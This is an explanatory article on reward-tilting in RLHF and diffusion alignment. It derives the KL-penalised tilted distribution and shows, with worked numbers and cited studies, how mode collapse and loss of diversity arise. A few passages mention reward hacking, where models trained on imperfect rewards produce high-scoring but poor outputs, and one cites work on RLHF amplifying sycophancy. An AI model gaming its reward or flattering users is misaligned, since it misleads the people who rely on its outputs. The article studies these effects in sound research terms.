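# Reward-tilting: aligning generative models to human preferences without mode collapse

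## Pre-trained models, human preferences and the loss of diversity

Reward-tilting adapts a generative model, such as an image generator or the language model behind a chatbot, to human preferences. It makes outputs that people would rate highly more likely and other outputs less likely, while keeping the model close to what it produced before. The best-known method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT. Models adapted this way usually give better answers, but they also tend to keep giving much the same answer. In the extreme case, called mode collapse, nearly all outputs are of one or a few kinds, and other good outputs become rare or vanish.

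### Generative models and sampling

A generative model is a probability distribution over possible outputs. Developers fit a neural network to a large collection of texts or images so that its distribution approximates the unknown distribution the collection came from, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) explains. The model then produces an output by sampling, which means drawing one at random, with likelier outputs drawn more often. Two draws for the same prompt will usually differ, and how much they differ depends on how widely the distribution spreads its probability.

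A language model builds its distribution from tokens, which are words or parts of words. The sentence "I just got a funky phone case!" makes nine tokens in an example from Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, with "funky" split into "fun" and "ky". Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer y of L tokens is the product of these:

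$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

If the next-token probabilities along a three-token answer are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the model gives that answer 18% of the time. To sample an answer, the model draws a token, appends it to the text, and repeats until it draws an end marker.

Most image generators are instead diffusion or flow models. To train a diffusion model, developers add increasing amounts of random noise to images until only noise remains, and the network learns to remove it a little at a time. Sampling starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, so that coarse structure appears first and detail later. A flow model learns a velocity field, which gives the direction to move at each point on the way from noise to picture. In both cases, different starting noise leads to different pictures.

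### Why pre-training is not enough

Pre-training teaches a model to reproduce a large collection of data, much of which no user would ask for. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pre-trained model from Meta, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, online gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, the same base model after further training, names Bush, adds his dates in office and stops.

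Predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, made this point and found that labelers preferred the outputs of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Image models have the same problem, since a pre-trained model can give equal probability to a picture people like and one they dislike, as *Reinforcing Few-step Generators via Reward-Tilted Distribution Matching* (2026) notes. Users want more than a likely picture. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) lists a match with the prompt, visual appeal and physical consistency among the qualities they want.

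The usual first remedy for language models is supervised fine-tuning, which continues next-token training on prompts paired with good answers. Preference training starts from the pre-trained or fine-tuned model, which then serves as the reference model, p_ref.

### From comparisons to a reward

People often cannot write down what makes an answer good, but they can say which of two answers they prefer. Xiao and colleagues use the prompt "Please suggest a drink", with one answer suggesting coffee and the other tea. A labeler picks one, and developers collect such choices over many prompts.

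The Bradley-Terry model turns the choices into scores. It assumes that each answer has a score r, the reward, and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If coffee scores 2 and tea scores 1, the formula predicts that coffee wins 73% of the comparisons. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same prediction, so the reward has no natural zero. Inverting the formula converts a 75-to-25 split of opinion into a reward gap of ln 3, or about 1.1.

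In practice the scores come from a reward model, usually a language model with an extra output that returns a single number. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the labeler's choice.

A single score per answer cannot show that different people prefer different answers. Xiao and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 37% and 23% from two earlier projects with trained labelers. They then consider a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. An accurate reward model gives the two answers nearly equal scores, 0.04 apart, but a language model that perfectly maximised its average reward would give the majority's answer every time. The minority answer disappears even though the reward model is accurate, because the average reward is highest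 when all the probability is on the best-scoring answer, however narrow its lead.

### Entropy, KL divergence and modes

Two quantities describe what has happened in such a case. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\ln p(y)$$

It is zero when one output has all the probability and highest when all outputs are equally likely. The Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another:

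$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The KL divergence D(p ‖ q) measures how much more probable samples from p are, on average, under p than under q. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same, and swapping them generally changes its value. Here p_θ is the model being trained and p_ref is the reference model. The reverse KL divergence, D(p_θ ‖ p_ref), averages over samples from the model being trained, while the forward KL divergence, D(p_ref ‖ p_θ), averages over samples from the reference model.

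Suppose the reference model suggests coffee half of the time and tea the other half, and training pushes the model toward coffee.

| Trained model: coffee / tea | Entropy | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% / 10% | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.06 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 100% / 0% | 0 | 0.69 | infinite |

Forward KL grows without limit as the trained model's probability of tea approaches zero, because the reference model still produces tea. Reverse KL levels off at ln 2. Tea then adds nothing to the sum, but the probability that moved to coffee does. In general, a model that drops some outcomes and keeps the others in their old proportions has a reverse KL of −ln(s), where s is the share of the reference probability it kept. The penalty for dropping outcomes is therefore finite, and small if the reference model rarely produced them. *TMPO* (2026),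 a paper on training diffusion models, slightly overstates this when it describes reverse KL as letting a model collapse to a single mode "without penalty".

Reverse KL becomes infinite in the opposite case, when the trained model produces something the reference model never would. Most RLHF systems use reverse KL to penalise departures from the reference model. This penalty guards well against strange outputs but does less to stop the trained model losing outputs the reference model would produce. Standard pre-training of language models maximises the likelihood of the data, which Lai and colleagues show amounts to minimising forward KL from the data to the model. This forces the model to leave some probability on everything the data contain, good or bad.

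Real outputs number in the billions, so researchers speak of modes, which are regions of similar outputs that hold much of a distribution's probability, rather than of single outcomes. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, for example, West and Potts (2025) asked Llama 3.1 and four tuned versions of it for a random integer from 0 to 10, and collected 1,500 valid answers from each. The base model's answers were fairly close to uniform. The tuned versions strongly favoured 7, and Meta's own tuned version gave 7 most of the time. But 7 was already the base model's most frequent answer, so tuning had sharpened an existing mode.

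### One prompt with many good answers

A request such as "Write a metaphor involving time" has no single right answer. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model an opening to complete ("Here is a metaphor about time: time is"). Its completions compared time to things as varied as a rubber band and a worm. Many were untidy, and the software used to extract the metaphors had trouble finding them. The paper also prints one answer from each of four tuned models at three stages of tuning. All twelve answers compare time to a river, most of them in smooth, rather literary sentences. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which made this prompt well known, lists similar answers, such as "Time is a river, ceaselessly flowing, carrying us along its currents."

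*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) tested this example on 15 recent models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A river still appeared in 80.5% of the 750 metaphors about time it collected. The rest were scattered over many less common comparisons, including a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier, and did not form the second large cluster, around time as a weaver, that *Artificial Hivemind* had described. Time was among the least diverse of the twelve topics tested, so answers to other prompts should be less concentrated.

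The reward did not cause all of the loss of diversity. In the experiments of Fortier and colleagues, answers to open-ended prompts were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, the average similarity between answers to the same prompt was 0.79 after supervised fine-tuning and rose only to 0.83 by the end of tuning, where 1 means identical. Llama's base model also converged when the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the plain opening, choosing a river 87% of the time. The preference was latent in the pre-trained model, and an assistant-like context was enough to bring it out. The reference model in RLHF is usually the fine-tuned one, so staying close to it preserves only the diversity that remains after fine-tuning.

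Comparisons of base and tuned models show the same pattern well beyond metaphors. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions and grouped those that shared much of their wording. Answers from the base version of Qwen3-14B formed an average of 9.26 groups per question, compared with 3.58 for the tuned version. Grouping by wording probably overstates the base model's diversity, because two phrasings of one idea can count as two answers. The paper attributes the drop to alignment, but its comparison cannot separate the effect of preference training from that of the instruction tuning that came before it.

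The gain in quality is equally clear. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 through its training and scored its stories for quality and variety. Sixteen stories for one prompt amounted to about 6.9 effectively different stories from the base model and about 2.6 from the fully tuned models. Yet an AI judge preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that the base version of Llama-3-8B is 3.15 times more diverse than the aligned version, which scores 5.95 times higher on quality. The quality ratio means little if the scores came from a Bradley-Terry reward model, since adding a constant to every score would change the ratio.

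### Reward, coherence and diversity

Low reward, lost coherence and lost diversity are separate failures. Llama's ramble about 2006 is readable but has low reward because it is not what someone asking about the president wants. Models lose coherence when training optimizes an imperfect reward too strongly. Lambert's examples include repeated text, sudden switches of language and strings of special characters, and the measured reward can stay high while this happens. A single sample can reveal low reward or lost coherence, but detecting lost diversity requires comparing many samples for the same prompt, because each answer may be excellent on its own.

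The failures can also occur together. In text-to-image models, *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes reward training that leads to high scores for poor pictures and a severe loss of variety. It treats both as forms of reward hacking but examines quality and diversity separately. That is sensible because diversity can also fall when a model improves, since a model that stops making mistakes gives fewer different answers. Karouzos and colleagues estimated that, when they counted only correct answers, 83% of the fall remained on a test of following precise instructions and 38% on a set of programming problems, where most of the lost variety had been in errors.

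Developers usually aim to raise a model's expected reward while limiting its deviation from the pre-trained distribution, a goal that *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) states for image generators. The standard formal version of this compromise is the reward-tilted distribution, which multiplies each output's probability under the pre-trained reference model by an exponential of its reward. The central question is how much reward a model can gain and how much fidelity to the reference model it loses in the process. The model has to stay both coherent and diverse, and a low overall divergence does not guarantee both. For example, a model can drop a mode that held a tenth of the reference model's probability at a reverse KL of only about 0.1.

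## The reward-tilted distribution and the objective behind it

Preference training needs an objective, a single number that measures how good a model's output distribution is. Expected reward, the average score of the model's outputs, fails as an objective even though it is the obvious choice. A small example shows why. Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, A, B, C and D, which the reference model gives with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The reward model scores them 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the rarest answer is the best. The reference model's expected reward is 0.55.

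### Maximising reward alone

Moving one percentage point of probability from A to D adds 0.02 to the expected reward, and moving it from B or C to D adds 0.01. These gains stay the same however much probability D already has, because the expected reward is a weighted average. Each transfer therefore raises the expected reward until D has all the probability and the expected reward is 2. This distribution is called a point mass.

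Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, state the general result that a single best output gets all the probability, as in the earlier example of a question that split people 51 to 49. If several outputs tie for the highest reward, there are infinitely many solutions, as Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, because any division of the probability among them scores equally well, including giving it all to one.

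Collapse is then the correct solution to the problem as posed. Korbak and colleagues stress that even a perfect search over outputs would not prevent it. They also list tasks where researchers had seen reward training make text less fluent or less varied, including translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation.

### Adding a penalty for leaving the reference model

The standard remedy subtracts a penalty proportional to the reverse KL divergence from the reference model. For a single prompt, the objective for a distribution p is

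$$J(p) = \sum_y p(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The penalty weight β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of KL divergence, where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The point mass on D has a KL divergence of ln(1/0.05), or 3.00 nats. With β = 1, its objective is 2 − 3.00 = −1.00, which is worse than the reference model's 0.55.

Some rearranging gives the best distribution. Writing out the KL divergence and taking −β outside the sum gives

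$$J(p) = -\beta \sum_y p(y)\left[\ln\frac{p(y)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - \frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right] = -\beta \sum_y p(y)\,\ln\frac{p(y)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The last expression looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms in the denominator do not add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, Z, turns them into a probability distribution, the reward-tilted distribution:

$$p^*(y) = \frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

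Replacing the denominator with Z·p*(y) and separating out the constant leaves

$$J(p) = \beta \ln Z \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p^*)$$

The first term does not depend on p. The second is never positive and is zero only when p equals p*. So p* is the only distribution that maximizes the objective, and raising the objective is the same as lowering the reverse KL divergence from the model to p*. The divergence in the penalty is different because it measures the distance to the reference model. *DreOPD* (2026), a paper on flow models, gives the same derivation for continuous outputs such as images, with integrals in place of the sums.

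*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier. At the best distribution, no small transfer of probability between two outputs can improve the objective, so r(y) − β ln(p(y)/p_ref(y)) must have the same value for every output. Outputs with higher rewards must therefore have a higher ratio p(y)/p_ref(y), so that the larger penalty cancels the extra reward.

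The result is much older than language models, and researchers who fine-tune them largely rediscovered it. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces it through control theory and reinforcement learning, and notes that physicists know p* as a Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution.

### The example at different penalty weights

The table applies the formula to the four answers, whose rewards are 0, 1, 1 and 2. KL divergence and entropy are in nats.

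| β | A | B | C | D | Mean reward | KL from reference | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tilt | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.55 | 0 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 0.239 | 0.390 | 0.195 | 0.177 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.076 | 0.338 | 0.169 | 0.416 | 1.34 | 0.80 | 1.23 |
| 0.25 | 0.003 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.856 | 1.85 | 2.25 | 0.52 |
| Approaching 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3.00 | 0 |

At β = 1, for instance, D's weight is 0.05 × e², or 0.369. The four weights add up to 2.093, so D's probability is 0.177. B and C have the same reward, and B stays twice as likely as C at every positive β.

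As β falls, the mean reward and the KL divergence rise steadily, but entropy rises and then falls. The mild tilt at β = 1 makes the answers more diverse than the reference model's because it moves probability from a common, low-reward answer to rarer ones.

A formula from *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) helps explain when this happens. Tilting raises the average of any quantity that has a positive covariance with exp(r/β) among the reference model's outputs. One such quantity is surprise, −ln p_ref(y), which is large for outputs the reference model rarely gives. The change in entropy equals the rise in average surprise minus the KL divergence from the reference model. At β = 1, average surprise rises by 0.39 nats and the KL divergence is 0.20, so entropy rises by 0.19. At β = 0.25, average surprise rises by 1.63 nats, but the KL divergence is 2.25, so entropy falls by 0.62.

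A mild tilt reduces diversity instead when the reference model's most probable answer also has the highest reward. With the rewards reversed to 2, 1, 1 and 0, tilting at β = 1 lowers the entropy from 1.14 to 0.77. The objective contains no term for diversity, so whether diversity rises or falls depends on how the rewards relate to the reference probabilities.

### The normalising constant

The sum Z, which physicists call the partition function, makes the probabilities of p* add up to 1. It is easy to calculate for four answers but infeasible for real outputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible answers of just twenty tokens. Z also has to be calculated separately for each prompt, since the reference probabilities and the rewards change with the prompt.

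Z is also the average of exp(r/β) over outputs drawn from the reference model, the form used in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026). It can therefore be estimated from samples, which works well for a mild tilt but badly for a strong one. At β = 0.25, answer D accounts for 86% of Z, but the reference model produces it only 5% of the time. About 36% of the time, a set of twenty samples contains no D, and the estimate is then typically around 26, while the true value is 174.

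Many uses of p* do not need Z. The term β ln Z in the objective is the same for every model, so it does not affect which model is best. Z also cancels when comparing the probabilities of two outputs for the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses this cancellation to train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. Sampling from p* is harder, because one can know the relative weights of any two outputs without knowing which outputs have high weight.

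### The reference model as prior, the reward as evidence

Korbak and colleagues interpret the same formula as Bayesian inference. The reference model is the prior over outputs, exp(r/β) is the strength of the evidence for each output, and p* is the posterior, which is the prior updated on that evidence.

The reading is exact if the rewards are zero or negative, because exp(r/β) is then a probability. In an example from Korbak and colleagues, the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, p* is the reference model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

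If rewards have a fixed maximum, subtracting it from every reward makes them all at most 0, so the weights are at most 1 and can serve as probabilities. Subtracting the same number from every reward divides all the weights, and Z, by the same factor, so p* does not change. It therefore does not matter that Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero. In the four-answer example, subtracting 2 gives rewards of −2, −1, −1 and 0. At β = 1, the weights are then 0.14, 0.37, 0.37 and 1. Drawing answers from the reference model and keeping each one with its probability would keep 28% of them, and the kept answers would follow p* exactly.

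The scale of the rewards matters because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. In Bayesian terms, setting β = 0.25 counts the same evidence four times. When the reward comes from a single reward model, a small β gives its scores far more weight than one assessment would justify, unless they are known to be very accurate.

The Bayesian reading explains why the reference model belongs in the formula, but it does not determine how large β should be. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it offers little help with such choices and does not explain why experiments had found reward growing roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

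### Weak tilts, strong tilts and impossible outputs

As β grows, exp(r/β) approaches 1 for every output and p* approaches the reference model. For large β, the gain in mean reward is about V/β, where V is the variance of the reward among the reference model's outputs, and the KL divergence is about V/(2β²). The divergence shrinks faster than the gain, so the first improvements in reward require little divergence from the reference model. In the example at β = 10, the mean reward rises by 0.035 with a KL divergence of less than 0.002 nats.

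As β approaches zero, p* concentrates on the outputs with the highest reward. A single best output gets all the probability in the limit, while tied outputs share it in the same proportions as under the reference model. Ties matter when a program marks answers only as right or wrong, as it often does in mathematics and coding. Dymetman proves that the limit in this case is the reference model restricted to correct answers, and that this distribution is closer to the reference model in reverse KL than any other with only correct answers.

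This limit differs from setting β to exactly zero. With no penalty, the objective gives no reason to preserve the reference model's variety, so a model that gives one correct answer every time scores as well as one that keeps the whole range of correct answers. This matters in practice because, as *GUI-Libra* (2026) notes, many recent systems trained on checkable rewards drop the KL term for efficiency. Dymetman mentions another motive, the view that the penalty is too conservative for long chains of reasoning.

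At any positive β, an output with zero probability under the reference model also has zero probability under p*, because p* multiplies the reference probability by exp(r/β). The penalty also rules out such outputs, because the reverse KL divergence is infinite for any model that produces one, and no finite reward can offset that.

Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, because the usual final step of the network makes every token's probability positive. The practical limit is sampling. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) observes that many correct answers are so improbable that a realistic number of samples will never include them. Suppose an answer has a reference probability of 10⁻²⁰ and a reward of 2, while every other answer has a reward of 0. At β = 0.04, the tilt multiplies its weight by e⁵⁰, which gives it 98% of the probability under p*. But a training run that starts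 from the reference model and learns from its own samples would almost certainly never sample it. Training can raise a rare answer's probability only if the model occasionally samples that answer or learns about it indirectly from similar ones.

### The trade-off between reward and KL

Each value of β gives one pair of numbers, a mean reward and a KL divergence from the reference model. Together these pairs trace a curve called the reward-KL frontier. No distribution can lie beyond it, because p* has the smallest possible KL divergence for its mean reward. Dymetman's proof rests on an identity that holds for any distribution q with the same mean reward as p*:

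$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p^*) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^* \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The KL divergence from q to the reference model equals the divergence from p* to the reference model plus the divergence from q to p*. Suppose that, as a simple alternative to tilting, a system answers D outright 26.7% of the time and otherwise samples from the reference model. Its mean reward is 0.94, the same as that of p* at β = 1, but its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.33 nats rather than 0.20. It puts more probability on both D and A than p* does.

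The slope of the frontier at the point for a given β equals β. Near the point for β = 1, a small increase in KL divergence raises reward by about 1 per nat, compared with 0.25 per nat near the point for β = 0.25. Choosing β therefore sets the smallest reward gain per nat that justifies moving further from the reference model.

Developers can also fix a KL budget and maximise reward within it. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, prove that each budget has a unique solution, which is again a tilted distribution. They set the budget separately for every prompt, so β can vary from prompt to prompt. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, limits the average KL divergence over all prompts, which leads to a single β. Prompts on which the rewards vary widely can then use much more of the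 budget than others. In practice, the KL penalty and the KL budget overlap, since developers often adjust β during training to hold the KL divergence near a chosen value, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes.

Yang and colleagues also show that a model close to the frontier must be close to p*. If a model stays within the KL budget and its mean reward is within ε of the best possible, its reverse KL divergence to p* is at most ε/β. They find that, under simplifying assumptions, best-of-n sampling, which draws several outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward, comes close to the frontier in this sense.

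Mroueh's work accounts for much of the square-root pattern that Korbak and colleagues had left unexplained. If rewards under the reference model have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, then for any model

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r] \;\le\; \sqrt{2\sigma^2\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

where σ measures the spread of the rewards. Under this assumption, doubling the maximum possible gain takes four times the KL divergence, whatever the training method. In the four-answer example σ can be set to 1, because the rewards span a range of 2. The bound at β = 1 is then 0.63, while the actual gain is 0.39.

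The frontier describes the measured reward, which is only an estimate of what people want. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much true reward a given amount of preference data can support. In their theoretical model, true reward grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence until the divergence reaches about the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Moving further from the reference model brings no more true reward, so a sensible KL budget depends on how much preference data there is. To test the prediction, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges and trained much smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. The predicted curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

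### Choosing a target and approximating it

The formula for p* specifies a target distribution but not how to build a model that matches it. Korbak and colleagues treat choosing the target and training the model as separate tasks. A developer can choose a target that doesn't represent what people want, or choose a good target and train a model that doesn't match it.

Exponential tilting is only one way to define the target. Korbak and colleagues describe a system that must never use curse words but may otherwise write as before. Its target gives every text with a curse word zero probability and leaves the relative probabilities of all other texts unchanged. In his thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) argues that RLHF is a special case of distribution matching, a broader approach that trains a model toward a chosen target.

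The formula for the objective also gives a model's shortfall from the best possible value, which *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) calls regret. It equals β times the reverse KL divergence from the model to p*. At β = 1 in the four-answer example, the best possible value is 0.74 and the point mass on D falls short by 1.73. At β = 0.25, the best value is 1.29 and the point mass reaches 1.25. This fully collapsed model is then within 0.04 of the optimum, even though the target puts 14% of its probability on other answers. The objective is still highest at p*, but when β is small it barely penalises a model that drops part of the target.

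How much of the target the model drops also depends on what its network can represent. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) minimised reverse KL to fit distributions to targets with several peaks. A single bell curve covered one peak and missed the rest, but a flexible distribution with a separate probability for each outcome matched the whole target. The common claim that minimising reverse KL leads to a single mode therefore applies mainly to models that cannot match the target.

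Dymetman gives an example of what can happen when a model cannot match the target exactly. Three of five possible answers are correct, and the reference model restricted to them has probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. One candidate model stays close to these proportions but is wrong 7% of the time. Another is wrong only 2% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the objective favours the second model once β falls below about 0.064, because a slight gain in accuracy then outweighs the loss of most of the variety among correct answers.

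Gradient training can also move away from the target for reasons unrelated to β. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a small transformer to multiply single digits, using a checker that accepted the correct answer and certain wrong ones. All accepted answers have the same reward, so tilting should not change the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which averaged 12.8% before training. When each wrong answer was accepted for only one of the 64 problems, this share fell to 2.5%. When the same wrong answer was accepted for every problem, the share averaged 16%, although runs ranged from 2% to 56%. The network uses the same parameters for all problems, so rewarding or penalizing an answer to one problem also changes that answer's probability on others. The formula for p* treats each prompt separately, so it leaves out this effect.

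## How tilt strength and reference probabilities decide which modes survive

The formula for the reward-tilted distribution p* also gives the proportions in which it mixes any two answers. GX-Chen and colleagues divide the formula for p*(a) by the formula for p*(b). The normalising constant Z cancels, and taking logarithms leaves

$$\ln\frac{p^*(a)}{p^*(b)} = \ln\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)} + \frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}$$

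The equation involves only the two answers being compared, so their rewards, their reference probabilities and β are enough to predict which one p* favours and by how much. GX-Chen and colleagues use this identity to argue that the target itself often lacks diversity, so that even a perfectly trained model would collapse. They call a distribution multimodal only if all high-reward outputs have high probability, which is a stricter standard than keeping the reference model's variety.

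### Equal reference probabilities

When the reference model gives two answers the same probability, the ratio of their probabilities under p* is exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the gap between their rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues take Δ = 0.1 and β = 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used β. The better answer is then e¹⁰⁰ times as likely as the other. If these rewards were Bradley-Terry scores, people would prefer the better answer only 52.5% of the time.

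| β | Ratio for a reward gap of 0.1 | Largest gap that keeps the ratio below 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 6.9 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.69 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 | 0.069 |
| 0.001 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ | 0.0069 |

The last column equals β times ln 1,000. At β = 0.001, an answer almost disappears if it scores 0.01 below another that was equally common before tilting.

In the earlier example of a question that split people 51 to 49, the two answers' scores were 0.04 apart. If the reference model gave both answers equal probability, p* would reproduce that split at β = 1 but favour the majority's answer by e⁴⁰ to 1 at β = 0.001. Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus does not remove the problem, because the bonus acts like a KL penalty with a uniform reference model.

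GX-Chen and colleagues tested the prediction by training an initially uniform distribution over 100 tokens for 3,000 gradient steps. When β was small, the distribution collapsed onto the token with the highest reward. A large β made it cover more of the high-reward tokens but also put more probability on low-reward ones.

A real mode contains many outputs with different rewards. Its total probability under p* is proportional to its reference probability times the average of exp(r/β) over its outputs, and at small β the highest-reward outputs dominate that average. Suppose two modes are equally likely under the reference model. Every output in the first scores 0.5, while in the second, 90% of outputs score 0.4 and 10% score 0.7. At β = 1 the first mode is slightly more likely. At β = 0.05 the second is 5.6 times as likely as the first, although its average reward is lower.

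### Equal rewards

When a program marks answers only as right or wrong, any two correct answers get the same reward, so the reward term in the identity is zero. The ratio of their probabilities therefore keeps its reference value at every β, as with B and C in the four-answer example. In one simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, one mode was 15 times as likely as an equally good one under the reference model, and it was still 15 times as likely after training.

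Lowering β therefore never makes a rare good answer more likely relative to a common one, though it can raise the rare answer's own probability. Suppose the reference model solves a problem by one method 30% of the time, by a rarer method 2% of the time, and fails otherwise. As β approaches zero, the probability of failure also approaches zero, and the probabilities of the two methods approach 93.75% and 6.25%. The ratio between them is still 15 to 1, but the chance that sixteen samples include the rarer method rises from 28% to 64%.

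Entropy is misleading here because, with all failures counted as one outcome, it falls from 0.70 to 0.23 nats even though the mix of correct methods has not changed. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) therefore treats a change in the distribution within the correct set as the real concern.

A 15-to-1 split is still a failure by the standard of GX-Chen and colleagues, but Dymetman treats the reference model restricted to correct answers as the natural target. They disagree about whether to preserve the reference proportions, which may reflect how natural or reliable each method is, or only how often it appeared in the training data.

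If the reference model is already diverse, preserving its proportions can be enough to maintain diversity. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters using KL penalties from 0.001 to 0.3. On the PantryPlan task, the initial model had a diversity score of 0.91, and the model trained at β = 0.3 scored 0.93. At least one of eight attempts succeeded 82.5% of the time. But a penalty strong enough to protect diversity can also prevent most of the learning. On another task, MathIR, the same penalty held that success rate to 20.7%, compared with 81.6% for a method that rehearses solutions found during training.

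### When rewards and reference probabilities both differ

A rarer answer with a higher reward can catch up with a common one. Setting the two probabilities equal in the identity gives the β at which this happens:

$$\beta = \frac{r(b)-r(a)}{\ln p_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)-\ln p_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}$$

GX-Chen and colleagues simulated a common mode with a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one with a reward of 1.0. The modes' log probabilities under the reference model were −4.05 and −5.95, so the rarer mode was 6.7 times less likely. By the formula, the preference should switch at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. In the simulation, it switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

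| β | Better mode's probability relative to the common mode's |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.15 | 0.79 |
| 0.132 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 1.8 |
| 0.05 | 22 |
| 0.01 | 1.1 × 10¹⁰ |

Raising β never pushes the ratio below its reference value of 0.15, so the better mode still appears in samples. But as β shrinks, the ratio grows without limit and the common mode disappears. Halving β from 0.10 to 0.05 turns a mild preference for the better mode into a ratio of 22 to 1.

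A single β cannot balance many modes at once. In the earlier example with answers A, B, C and D, the rare best answer D overtakes C at β = 0.91, A at 0.87 and B at 0.56. These crossing points vary between prompts, and if the better of two answers is also the more common one, no positive β balances the pair. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore propose MARA, which adjusts the rewards instead of β.

### Mode-seeking and mode-covering

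The identity describes where training should end. Much of the literature instead explains collapse by the direction of the KL divergence, using the rule that reverse KL seeks modes and forward KL covers them. The usual demonstration is the bell-curve fit described earlier, in which reverse KL fits the curve to one peak. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) shows that forward KL spreads the curve over both peaks. A bell curve has only one peak, so it cannot match both, and the choice of divergence determines where the errors fall.

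Even a bell curve fitted by reverse KL does not always settle on a single peak. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) fitted a bell curve to a distribution with two peaks and got a wide curve that covered both peaks and the valley between them. Reverse KL contains an entropy term that favours wide distributions, and this can outweigh the penalty for putting probability in the valley.

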